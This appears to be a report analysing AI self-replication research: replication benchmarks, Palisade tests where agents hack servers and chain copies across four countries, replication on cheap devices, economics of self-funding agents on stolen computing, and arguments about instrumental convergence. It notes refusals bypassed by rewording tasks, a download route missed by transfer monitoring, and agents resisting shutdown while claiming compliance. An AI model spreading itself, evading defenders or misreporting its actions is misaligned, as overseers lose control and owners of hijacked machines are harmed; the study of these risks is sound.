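In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested their four early agents on twelve tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others. The models the agents used are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly as a baseline.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai directly tested whether systems built on open-weight models could copy themselves. They put the models in a harness that could run commands on a computer and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate, live copy of the model was running at the end. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50%. OpenAI and Google had recently tested their own models and concluded that self-replication was still a long way off.

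However, Pan's systems started with nearly everything they needed. They already had access to both the weights and the place where the copy would go, so they didn't have to get into anyone else's machine or pay for one. Making the copy took about 30 steps of writing code and running commands, which language models could already do well. The systems adjusted when they hit errors rather than just following a script, but the team ran few trials.

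Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 systems in March 2025 and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues report that one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target. The 32-system study shows that the basic ability was already widespread among open-weight models in early 2025, but it provides little evidence on whether any of them could have spread to a machine that nobody had prepared.

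*RepliBench*, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, tests more of the steps in self-replication, but tests them separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The best of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

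That score measures how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so it can be much higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt. A model with a 7% chance on each attempt would score 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable if failures go unnoticed and have few consequences. It is less reasonable for a task such as opening an account with a cloud company, which may block an applicant after the first suspicious attempt.

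The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a benchmark for self-replication and found that models did well at obtaining computing power but poorly at copying themselves onto it and staying there. The models could rent servers but struggled with the identity checks that some providers require. One of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", comes close to testing full self-replication. The agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the copies then have to do the same.

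The institute cautioned that passing every part would not guarantee success at the whole. A system that succeeds at each of ten parts 90% of the time will finish the whole job only about 35% of the time if it gets one attempt at each part and any failure ends the job. A system that notices its failures and tries again can do much better, but testing the parts separately doesn't measure that ability. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. The institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

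Another benchmark from 2025, SOCK, grades a model's ability to copy itself separately from its ability to keep copies going. Its five tasks use ordinary command-line tools. The models tested had trouble keeping track of earlier work and making decisions when several agents were involved. Both skills matter more for sustaining a population of copies than for making a single copy.

### Breaking in before copying

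In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in one test. Each run used two simulated machines on a server with AI chips. The agent started on one, and the other ran a web application that the researchers had built with a single, simple security flaw. They instructed the agent to break into the second machine, obtain its login details, and install a full copy of a model and harness there. No person helped during the run. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

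Whether an agent was copying itself depended on the model. The Qwen models are open-weight, so their weights were on the starting machine and the agent copied those. Claude and GPT are hosted models, so Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install, to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they are as capable as today's hosted ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it had produced a running copy of Qwen rather than of itself.

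The researchers excluded refusals from their success rates. The last column of the table puts them back in.

| Model in the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
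| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, for the same reason that Kinniment and colleagues' overseers replaced them. Describing the task differently was often enough to get round the Qwen models' refusals, without any fine-tuning. Refusals also varied widely with the target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs in the main test, none in a second test and 78% in a third. The figures for all runs are still a better guide to what would happen if someone simply asked a model to copy itself, and for GPT-5.4 they are less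 than half as high as the figures that leave out refusals.

The rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which was released nine months later. With 36 runs for each model, the difference is far too large to be chance (the 95% confidence intervals are about 2–18% and 65–90%). Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called this rise the "genuinely new" part of the study.

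The researchers also recorded how far each run got, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Transferred the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the inference program | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 broke in every time, but it failed at moving a file of about 119 GB and getting a model to run at the other end. Nearly all the progress since then has been in the transfer and setup. The test therefore shows a large improvement in server administration, a skill that customers pay for and that developers have good reason to keep improving. It can't show whether the Claude models got better at hacking, because the targets were so easy that even the oldest model always broke in.

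The targets were designed to be easy to attack. Each had one security flaw and lacked the firewalls, monitoring and limits on repeated requests that protect many real websites. The applications also stored the machine's login details where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. The instructions named the machine to attack, and that machine already had chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues did not test finding vulnerable, suitably equipped servers on the internet, which they think would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

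They also point out that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, at 33%. That comparison is less reliable than the one between the Claude models. The intervals are wide, roughly 22–47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 20–50% for GPT-5.4. Their tasks also differed, since Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller file to a machine with one chip, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large. The Qwen agents could also pass the copying to a second agent that started with an empty record, whereas the GPT and Claude agents did everything in one session.

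In the runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 30 agents took full control of the target, but only 15 launched a second agent to do the copying. Later failures usually happened because the record of the work so far had grown too long or the transfer took too much time. A better harness might fix both problems without any change to the model. Nobody had tuned the harnesses or fine-tuned a model for this task, so a determined user could probably get higher scores from Qwen.

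Most successful agents copied the weights straight from the starting machine. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent instead worked out that the model was available on the Hugging Face website and downloaded it from there, which the researchers hadn't suggested. A defender who watches only for large transfers between machines on the same network would miss this download.

### Copies that make further copies

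Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could go on to copy itself, since a single copy doesn't show that a system can spread. They saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, started the new copy there, and gave it a different application to break into. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals.

Every copy had the same weights and each hop had a different target, so the falling rates don't show that the copies got worse. The agents took full control in 94% of runs at the second hop, so breaking in was not the main difficulty. Multiplying the rates suggests that an agent with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. An agent that could try again after a failure, or attack several machines at once, would be more likely to succeed.

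In one of the study's tests, run on rented servers, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it one set of instructions. It broke into a server in the United States, installed itself there, passed on the instructions and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and no person intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

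This meets the definition of self-replication used here, since each copy had its own weights and harness and made another that could do the same. It is a convincing demonstration, but the repeated runs are a much better measure of how often such a chain would succeed. The researchers had also chosen and equipped the servers, left a flaw in each target, and set up the network so that the same name always led to the next server. The copies had to break into the servers, but they did not have to find or pay for them.

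### Replication on cheap devices

All of these copies needed powerful chips. So did the agents in a University of Toronto study from June 2026. They scanned a cluster of GPU machines, broke into one and copied model weights to it, like a computer worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help). Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, asked whether replication needs such machines and published their results in October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

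They ran three main experiments, each of which tackled a different obstacle.

One experiment tested whether a small model could get inference working on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of device. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that the devices included Macs, a consumer graphics card and a small computer board. It identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B, which again installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than a copy of itself.

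Small models also did better when earlier instances left them notes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that first-generation instances succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%, though that was the best result and not a typical one. The weights did not change between generations, so this is some of the first evidence of how much a lineage of identical models could gain from inherited text alone, at almost no cost.

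Another experiment tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model by hand and had each box run two of the model's layers. The boxes cost about $825 in total and together produced 0.39 tokens a second.

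At that speed, a 150-token reply takes more than six minutes. If installing a copy on another device required 50,000 tokens of output, the writing alone would take about a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The experiment shows that a mid-sized model can run without a data centre, but no model copied anything in it.

The replication test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models that Zhou and Freeman tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, by 量子位's account, seven in the other. Five trials show that the model can do this, but they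 are too few to measure how reliably. With four successes in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 38% to 96%.

Zhou and Freeman gave GLM-5.2 two large advantages. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in. For this reason, they describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it, and it installed a model with 8 billion parameters on them instead. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists both among the limits the researchers stated.

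The second advantage matters more, because the spread would have stopped if someone had switched off the separate server. The installed models could produce text, but none of the smaller models that Zhou and Freeman tested could manage the whole process, so the copies could not have carried on alone. The experiment tested whether one model can install another across a network, which is a lower standard than the one Air and colleagues' Qwen chain met.

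A self-contained replicator would have to combine all three experiments. The model directing the spread would need to run on the devices it was spreading to, at roughly 0.39 tokens a second, and still leave a working successor. A model small enough to run on a single device is much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a model with a billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, the same as one of the TV boxes. Given a list of three devices it could control, the model also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This is one person's experiment with an older model, but it suggests that a model can run on cheap hardware without being reliable enough for a long job. Zhou and Freeman agree that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

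### When small models might catch up

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They found that models of this size can already do many of the separate steps but make mistakes when combining them.

The projection is compatible with the earlier result from Air and colleagues, whose Qwen3.6-27B had put the steps together five months before, because the two tests were hard in different ways. Air's agents faced one target at a time, on a powerful standard server, and could pass the copying to a fresh agent. Zhou and Freeman's agents had to spread through a group of devices with little memory and an operating system designed for televisions and phones. Small models can therefore already replicate on powerful servers, at least against weak targets, and the projection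 is about whether they can do so on more limited devices.

Even if the projection proves right, a 30-billion-parameter model would not fit on a single TV box and would have to run across several. In the experiment, people divided the model among the boxes. An AI worm would need to do that itself. It would also need to keep the model running when somebody unplugged a box, which would remove layers that no other box held. Zhou and Freeman allow for some further delay, writing that small replicators "may be possible soon after" the models reach GLM-5.2's level.

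### What critics said about the October study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. Nolan reports three complaints: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions explicitly told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login. According to the Dispute Index, Kurtzer concluded that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections.

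Some of these complaints are more damaging than others. Zhou and Freeman told the programs to spread, which is a fair objection to any claim that AI systems try to copy themselves unasked. Testing that would take a different kind of experiment. But Zhou and Freeman were testing whether the systems can copy themselves, and someone who released an AI worm on purpose would give it the same instructions.

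The open port is a more serious problem because it removes a whole stage of the job, gaining access to the device. The researchers had acknowledged this, and other studies had already tested that stage, though mostly on easy targets. Leaving it out is defensible if the purpose is to study installation on unfamiliar hardware, the most original part of Zhou and Freeman's work. But the four successes in five trials don't show how many real devices such a program could enter. Existing malware gives a partial indication. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices made up largely of cheap TV boxes and routers, exceeded two million devices at its peak, according to 量子位.

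Kurtzer's strongest point is that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the model that did the copying stayed in place and moved other models that could not do the copying themselves. Zhou and Freeman carefully say in their opening sentence that small models "may be months away" from being capable enough, but their title says that AI models "may be capable" of it without a data centre, which invites readers to think that one already has been. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, read the post more sympathetically, as a reminder to watch for when models cross such thresholds.

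None of this affects the May study in the same way, because Air and colleagues' Qwen agents had to break in and copied the same weights they were running on. It is unclear how much the weak targets and ready-made servers inflated the success rates, but repeating the test against normally defended machines could show this.

### Replication tests in company policies

Companies have given these tests less formal weight as scores have risen. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024, version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026, version 3.0 dropped it from the list of thresholds for them. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release.

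The change can be defended for a hosted model. The model cannot reach its own weights, so how well the company guards them may matter more than whether the model could install them. This defence doesn't apply to the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, because their weights are already public and later test results can't change that.

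## Whether an AI system could pay for itself

A copy on a rented chip costs about $66 a day to run. Researchers paid the bills in the replication tests. Outside a test, each copy would have to earn enough to pay its rent, find a sponsor or use computing power that somebody else was paying for.

### The budget of one instance

An instance breaks even when it earns as much in a day as it spends. If it earns less, it uses up its savings and stops.

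If r is higher, it can spend the surplus on copies. Suppose each copy costs k to set up. A population of N instances then has N(r − c) to spend each day, which pays for N(r − c)/k copies. The population grows by a fraction (r − c)/k per day and doubles in

ln 2 × k / (r − c) days,

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

The table shows one population that grows and one that dies out. All the figures are assumptions, though c is close to the rent for one H100. Most of k is a week's running costs, to keep the copy going until it finds work, and copying the files adds very little.

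| | Growing | Dying out |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per instance (r) | $90 a day | $50 a day |
| Running cost (c) | $70 a day | $70 a day |
| Cost of setting up a copy (k) | $500 | $500 |
| Surplus or loss | $20 surplus | $20 loss |
| Result | Population doubles every 17 days | An instance with $500 stops after 25 days |

The formula works best for a large population, because a single instance can't buy part of a copy. It would need to save for 25 days to buy its first one.

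Growth is very sensitive to earnings when the surplus is small. If r fell from $90 to $80, the doubling time would rise from 17 days to 35. Qu and colleagues point out that a population persists only if it adds instances faster than people shut them down. The growing population adds 4% a day, so it would shrink if hosting companies closed more than 4% of its accounts each day.

Copying is now so cheap that the supply of paid work would probably limit how fast the copies multiply. If a copy needed no savings and k were only the $5 it costs to send the files, the formula would give a doubling time of about four hours, but the copies could not find new customers that quickly.

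### Competition between copies

The formula treats r as fixed, but copies of one agent have the same skills and compete for the same jobs. Suppose customers spend $9,000 a day on the work this agent can do. Up to a hundred copies could each earn $90 a day. Ten copies would become a hundred in about two months, and after that each new copy would reduce what the others earn. At about 129 copies, each would earn $70 a day and growth would stop.

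Copies might also cut their prices to win work. The imagined scenario *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* includes an agent that bids below the market rate, wins more jobs and passes the strategy on to its descendants. The first agent to do this benefits, but once all its descendants bid low, none has an advantage and r is lower for everyone. Lower prices may attract new customers, but the copies would still have little power to charge more than their costs.

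An agent that runs on an open-weight model would struggle to keep a surplus even before it makes a copy, because anyone can download the same model, rent the same chip and offer the same service. Cheaper chips would not help for long, since competitors would pay less for them too. To keep a surplus, the agent would need something its competitors lack, such as a good reputation, private data or a better harness.

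### Finishing a job and getting paid for it

The best evidence on whether AI can do work that people pay for comes from a benchmark of freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. An agent receives the written brief and any files it needs. It succeeds if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

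The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the agents' submissions were incomplete or had files that would not open. A typical fault was an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, compared with 18–21% for the others it listed.

The expected payment for an agent that attempts a $200 project, and is paid only if the work is acceptable, has risen from $5 to about $83. To avoid losing money, the agent could spend no more than that on each attempt, successful or not. The true figure may be lower, because the projects that an agent can finish tend to be cheaper. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%.

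These "earnings" are notional, since no client paid the agents. Mazeika and colleagues assigned the work and left out projects that involved talking to a client or working in a team. The freelancers they recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the freelance website Upwork, which gave them a record to show new clients. A new agent would have no record, and at Fable 5.2's success rate it would disappoint nearly three clients in five.

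The $200 price is also what clients paid for a person's work. If Fable 5.2 can do the project, the client could subscribe to it directly instead of paying an independent agent. An agent can therefore charge less for freelance work as models get better at it. Mazeika and colleagues expected prices to fall and included a measure, "autoflation", of how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes when AI does the ones it can.

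### Businesses run by AI

A business has to find customers and set prices as well as do the work. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss.

Anthropic reports that in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding an AI "chief executive" helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the chief executive and the shopkeeper used the same model and shared many of the same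 weaknesses, so an agent may gain little by using a copy of itself as a supervisor.

This is the most encouraging result from an AI-run business, but it's still some way from self-sufficiency. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and people stocked the shelves, approved purchases and intervened in bad deals. Anthropic reported profit margins on the goods but not the cost of running the models. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

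Andon Labs has since opened two businesses to the public. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, as its manager. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human staff serve customers and fill the shelves. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

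The founders were right. By September only $60,000 remained, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month, though some of the money presumably went on one-off opening costs. People still approved Luna's decisions, and one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

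An agent called Mona manages the other business, a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

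A physical shop is a demanding test because it also has to pay rent and wages. But even with free premises, staff and coffee, the café would have made no profit on those days. A busier café might do better, since managing fifty sales probably doesn't take five times as much computing as managing ten. Neither business has yet attracted enough customers to test this.

### Agents built to fund themselves

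An agent that works only online avoids shop rent and wages. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Four used hosted models from Anthropic or Google, one used an OpenAI model, and one used a small model run locally. Each agent had a budget that fell with every call to its model, and an agent whose budget ran out counted as dead.

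None of the agents earned enough to keep running on the starting balance of $600. The researchers then gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, one agent sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the project's first earned income. Early in the experiment, the same agent had spent most of its daily budget on waking up every five minutes with nothing to do.

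The agents could do useful work when someone gave them a task, but Masumori and colleagues found them much weaker at finding work that would help them survive. The Remote Labor Index does not measure this gap. But the experiment probably understates what an agent could earn, because the researchers did not assign the agents particular jobs or tell them to focus on profit. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. People also created accounts for the agents and repaired them when they failed, so the agents did not earn even the $5 entirely on their own.

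Some of the same researchers tried a simpler design earlier. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program they ran on a cryptocurrency test network in 2022. The program worked as designed, but money on a test network has no real value, so the trial could not show whether anyone would pay for its services.

Spore.fun's agents handled much larger sums. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment using blockchain records, thousands of social media posts and interviews with two of its developers. Each agent promoted its own cryptocurrency token on the social network X and paid for computing from the proceeds. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings.

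The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By May 2025 all of them were gone, while the original had $114,072 in its wallet. That would pay for more than four years of operation at the $70 a day assumed earlier, if the agent could convert all of it into spendable money.

This money came from people who bought tokens, many of them presumably hoping to resell at a higher price, so we can't infer much from it about whether the agent could support itself by working. Such income can disappear as soon as buyers lose interest. Automated traders also bought new tokens before ordinary buyers could, and the developers twice rewrote the launch process to stop them. The developers could also shut down any agent.

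An agent may not need steady earnings, though, if it receives a large gift. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey ran on X, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, enough to run an agent on one H100 for nearly two years. However, copies of an agent cannot easily share its fame, so they could not all expect such a gift.

Conway Research's Automaton, an open-source agent released in 2026, has survival as an explicit goal. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the agent monitors its wallet, spends less when funds are low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can buy computing from Conway's own cloud service without a person opening an account or approving the purchase. There seems to be no independent record of what any Automaton has earned. The project is therefore evidence that people want self-funding agents and can build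 the payment system, but not that the agents can earn enough to cover their costs.

The developers of Spore.fun and Automaton also have a reason to promote self-funding agents, because their businesses can take in money from agents that run at a loss. Phala Network, whose team built Spore.fun, provides the computing that Spore.fun's agents rent, and Automaton's agents can be customers of Conway's cloud.

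### Accounts, contracts and repairs

Even a profitable agent needs people willing to do business with it. A cryptocurrency wallet solves part of this problem. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for inference or servers. New payment standards, such as x402, also let a program pay for what it uses without human approval.

Many online services are still set up for human customers. Masumori and colleagues' agents ran into phone verification and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Identity checks also caused trouble for the models tested with RepliBench. X requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer tools, so the company could cut off Spore.fun's agents no matter how well their computers were protected.

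In the shop and OpenLife trials, people filled these gaps. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease for the San Francisco shop and gave Luna a company credit card. An agent without such a sponsor could pay someone to open accounts in that person's name, but the person could then close the accounts or keep the money. The agent would also struggle to sue a client who refused to pay, since the law does not recognise it as a person.

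Agents also have to deal with faults and fraud. One OpenLife agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. This did no serious damage, but an agent that controls its own wallet could lose all its money to a better-planned trick. An attack that worked on one agent would probably also work on its copies.

### Power stations, chip factories and technicians

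An agent that pays for all its computing still depends on the people who supply that computing. At the consumption and price used earlier for training, electricity, including for cooling, accounts for only about $2.30 of an H100's daily rent. The rest has to cover the hardware, the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

A technician has to go to the machine when a fan or cable fails. When the chip wears out or becomes too slow to compete, a replacement has to come from one of the few factories that can make advanced chips. Those factories need specialised equipment, pure materials and skilled workers. No current AI system can do all of this by itself. Even the self-copying Moon factories in the 1980 NASA study would have imported their electronics.

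An agent can be self-sufficient even if it buys its chips, power and technical work from others, just as a bakery can support itself while buying its flour. The technicians may not know that their customer is an AI. But the agent couldn't outlast the economy that supplies its chips and power.

### Stolen computing power

An agent that takes over somebody else's computer no longer has to pay rent. In the earlier example, the dying population earned $50 a day per instance and spent $70, of which about $66 was rent. Without rent, each instance would spend about $4 a day and have a surplus of about $46. Even if k stayed at $500, the population would double every seven or eight days. In practice k would change, because a new copy would no longer need savings for its first week's rent, but its parent would have to find a suitable machine and break into it.

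If the copy also runs its own weights and uses no paid services, it may need no income. Its survival then depends on spreading faster than owners remove it. If owners found and deleted 10% of copies each day, each copy would have to produce a new one every ten days, on average, to keep the population stable. Each copy in Air and colleagues' chain took less than an hour to make, but on machines prepared in advance.

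Powerful chips are the most useful to steal, but their owners have good reason to watch them, because an intruder on an H100 uses time that could earn its owner $66 a day. Owners of cheap devices may be much less attentive, but these devices can do very little paid work. The 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment together produced about 34,000 tokens a day. At the price implied earlier for Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than the boxes ran, that output would be worth about 40 cents. A program on hijacked TV boxes might survive because somebody else pays for the electricity, but it would earn almost nothing to spend on better machines.

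## Whether AI systems try to copy themselves unasked

An AI agent that could pay for its own copies would still need something to cause it to copy itself. In nearly all the copying tests, researchers told the agent to replicate. Outside a test, a person might give it the same goal, the agent might copy itself to complete another task, or selection might favour agents that happen to copy themselves.

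The developers of Spore.fun have openly given AI systems the goal of copying themselves, and someone releasing an AI worm would do so in secret. Air and colleagues think even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents.

### Selection without a goal

Selection can spread copying among agents that have no goal of replicating. Suppose one agent in a thousand has instructions that happen to make it start copies of itself. If these agents increase by 2% a day while the number of other agents stays the same, they will make up half the population after about 350 days, without anyone having chosen this outcome.

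A tendency for AI systems to copy themselves unasked can spread only if the copies inherit it and multiply faster than people remove them. The tendency must first arise through fine-tuning or an edit to an agent's instruction files, since exact copying introduces no changes.

As long as people decide which agents keep running, selection should mostly favour agents that people find useful. An agent that runs up a bill by starting unwanted copies is likely to lose its account. The argument that selection favours self-copying is stronger for agents that pay their own running costs or run on stolen computers, because their survival depends less on anyone's approval. So far the evidence comes from experiments designed to make agents reproduce, such as Hintze's closed environments and Spore.fun, where people wrote the rules.

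### Copying as a means to an end

An agent might also copy itself because doing so helps with a task unrelated to replication. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their design. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

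The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in 2012 into what is now called the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Applied to copying, the argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses actions that it expects to further its goal.
2. The goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent, or another system with the same goal, keeps running.
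3. Copies on other machines make it more likely that at least one keeps running, and extra computing power lets them do more.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to copy itself and gather resources, whatever its goal is.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't require us to know the agent's goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates it with computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

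The first step may not describe language models well. They can pursue a task for hours, but it isn't obvious that they consistently choose whatever best serves one goal. Formal work on agents that do choose this way has not settled whether they tend to preserve themselves. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of mathematical models, most possible goals make it best to avoid shutdown, because shutdown rules out every other outcome. But *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the convergence argument, cites another analysis that found no general bias towards self-preservation.

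The second step has exceptions. An agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible has little reason to stay running. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives another example, in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker one might do best to destroy itself and leave the work to the stronger one. Similarly, once several copies with a shared goal are running, each has less reason to protect itself.

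### Whether a limited task gives the same reason

The third step depends heavily on the task. An agent told to make as much money as possible could use every additional copy that earns more than it costs, while an agent with one report to write needs only to finish it.

Suppose the report takes a week and each machine has a 1% chance of failing during that time, independently of the others. Copies improve the odds as follows:

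| Instances working on the report | Chance that at least one finishes | Gain from the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | – |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.99 percentage points |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.0099 percentage points |

The gain from each extra copy never quite reaches zero, so an agent that cared only about finishing the report, and lost nothing by copying itself, would always have some reason to make another. But a very small downside can outweigh that gain. If there were a 1% chance that the user would discover an unrequested copy and reject the work, the first copy would lower the chance of success from 99% to about 98.99%.

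A limited task therefore gives only a weak reason to replicate, and that reason ends when the task does. Many ordinary jobs have no clear end, though. Keeping a website online, for example, requires only modest computing, but the site could fail at any time.

### Useful does not mean likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power may help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, since other reasons can outweigh its usefulness. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

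Thorstad thinks today's language models have a similar grasp of competing values. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to reduce suffering.

What an agent says in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. When agents resisted, their words matched their actions in only 43% of cases. In another 35%, the agent said it would take the required step but never did.

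Thorstad is also arguing against a much stronger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Starting a backup on a second server takes far less motivation, and an agent with ordinary scruples might see nothing wrong with it. His objection is therefore more convincing against a violent takeover than against unrequested copying.

### Models facing replacement

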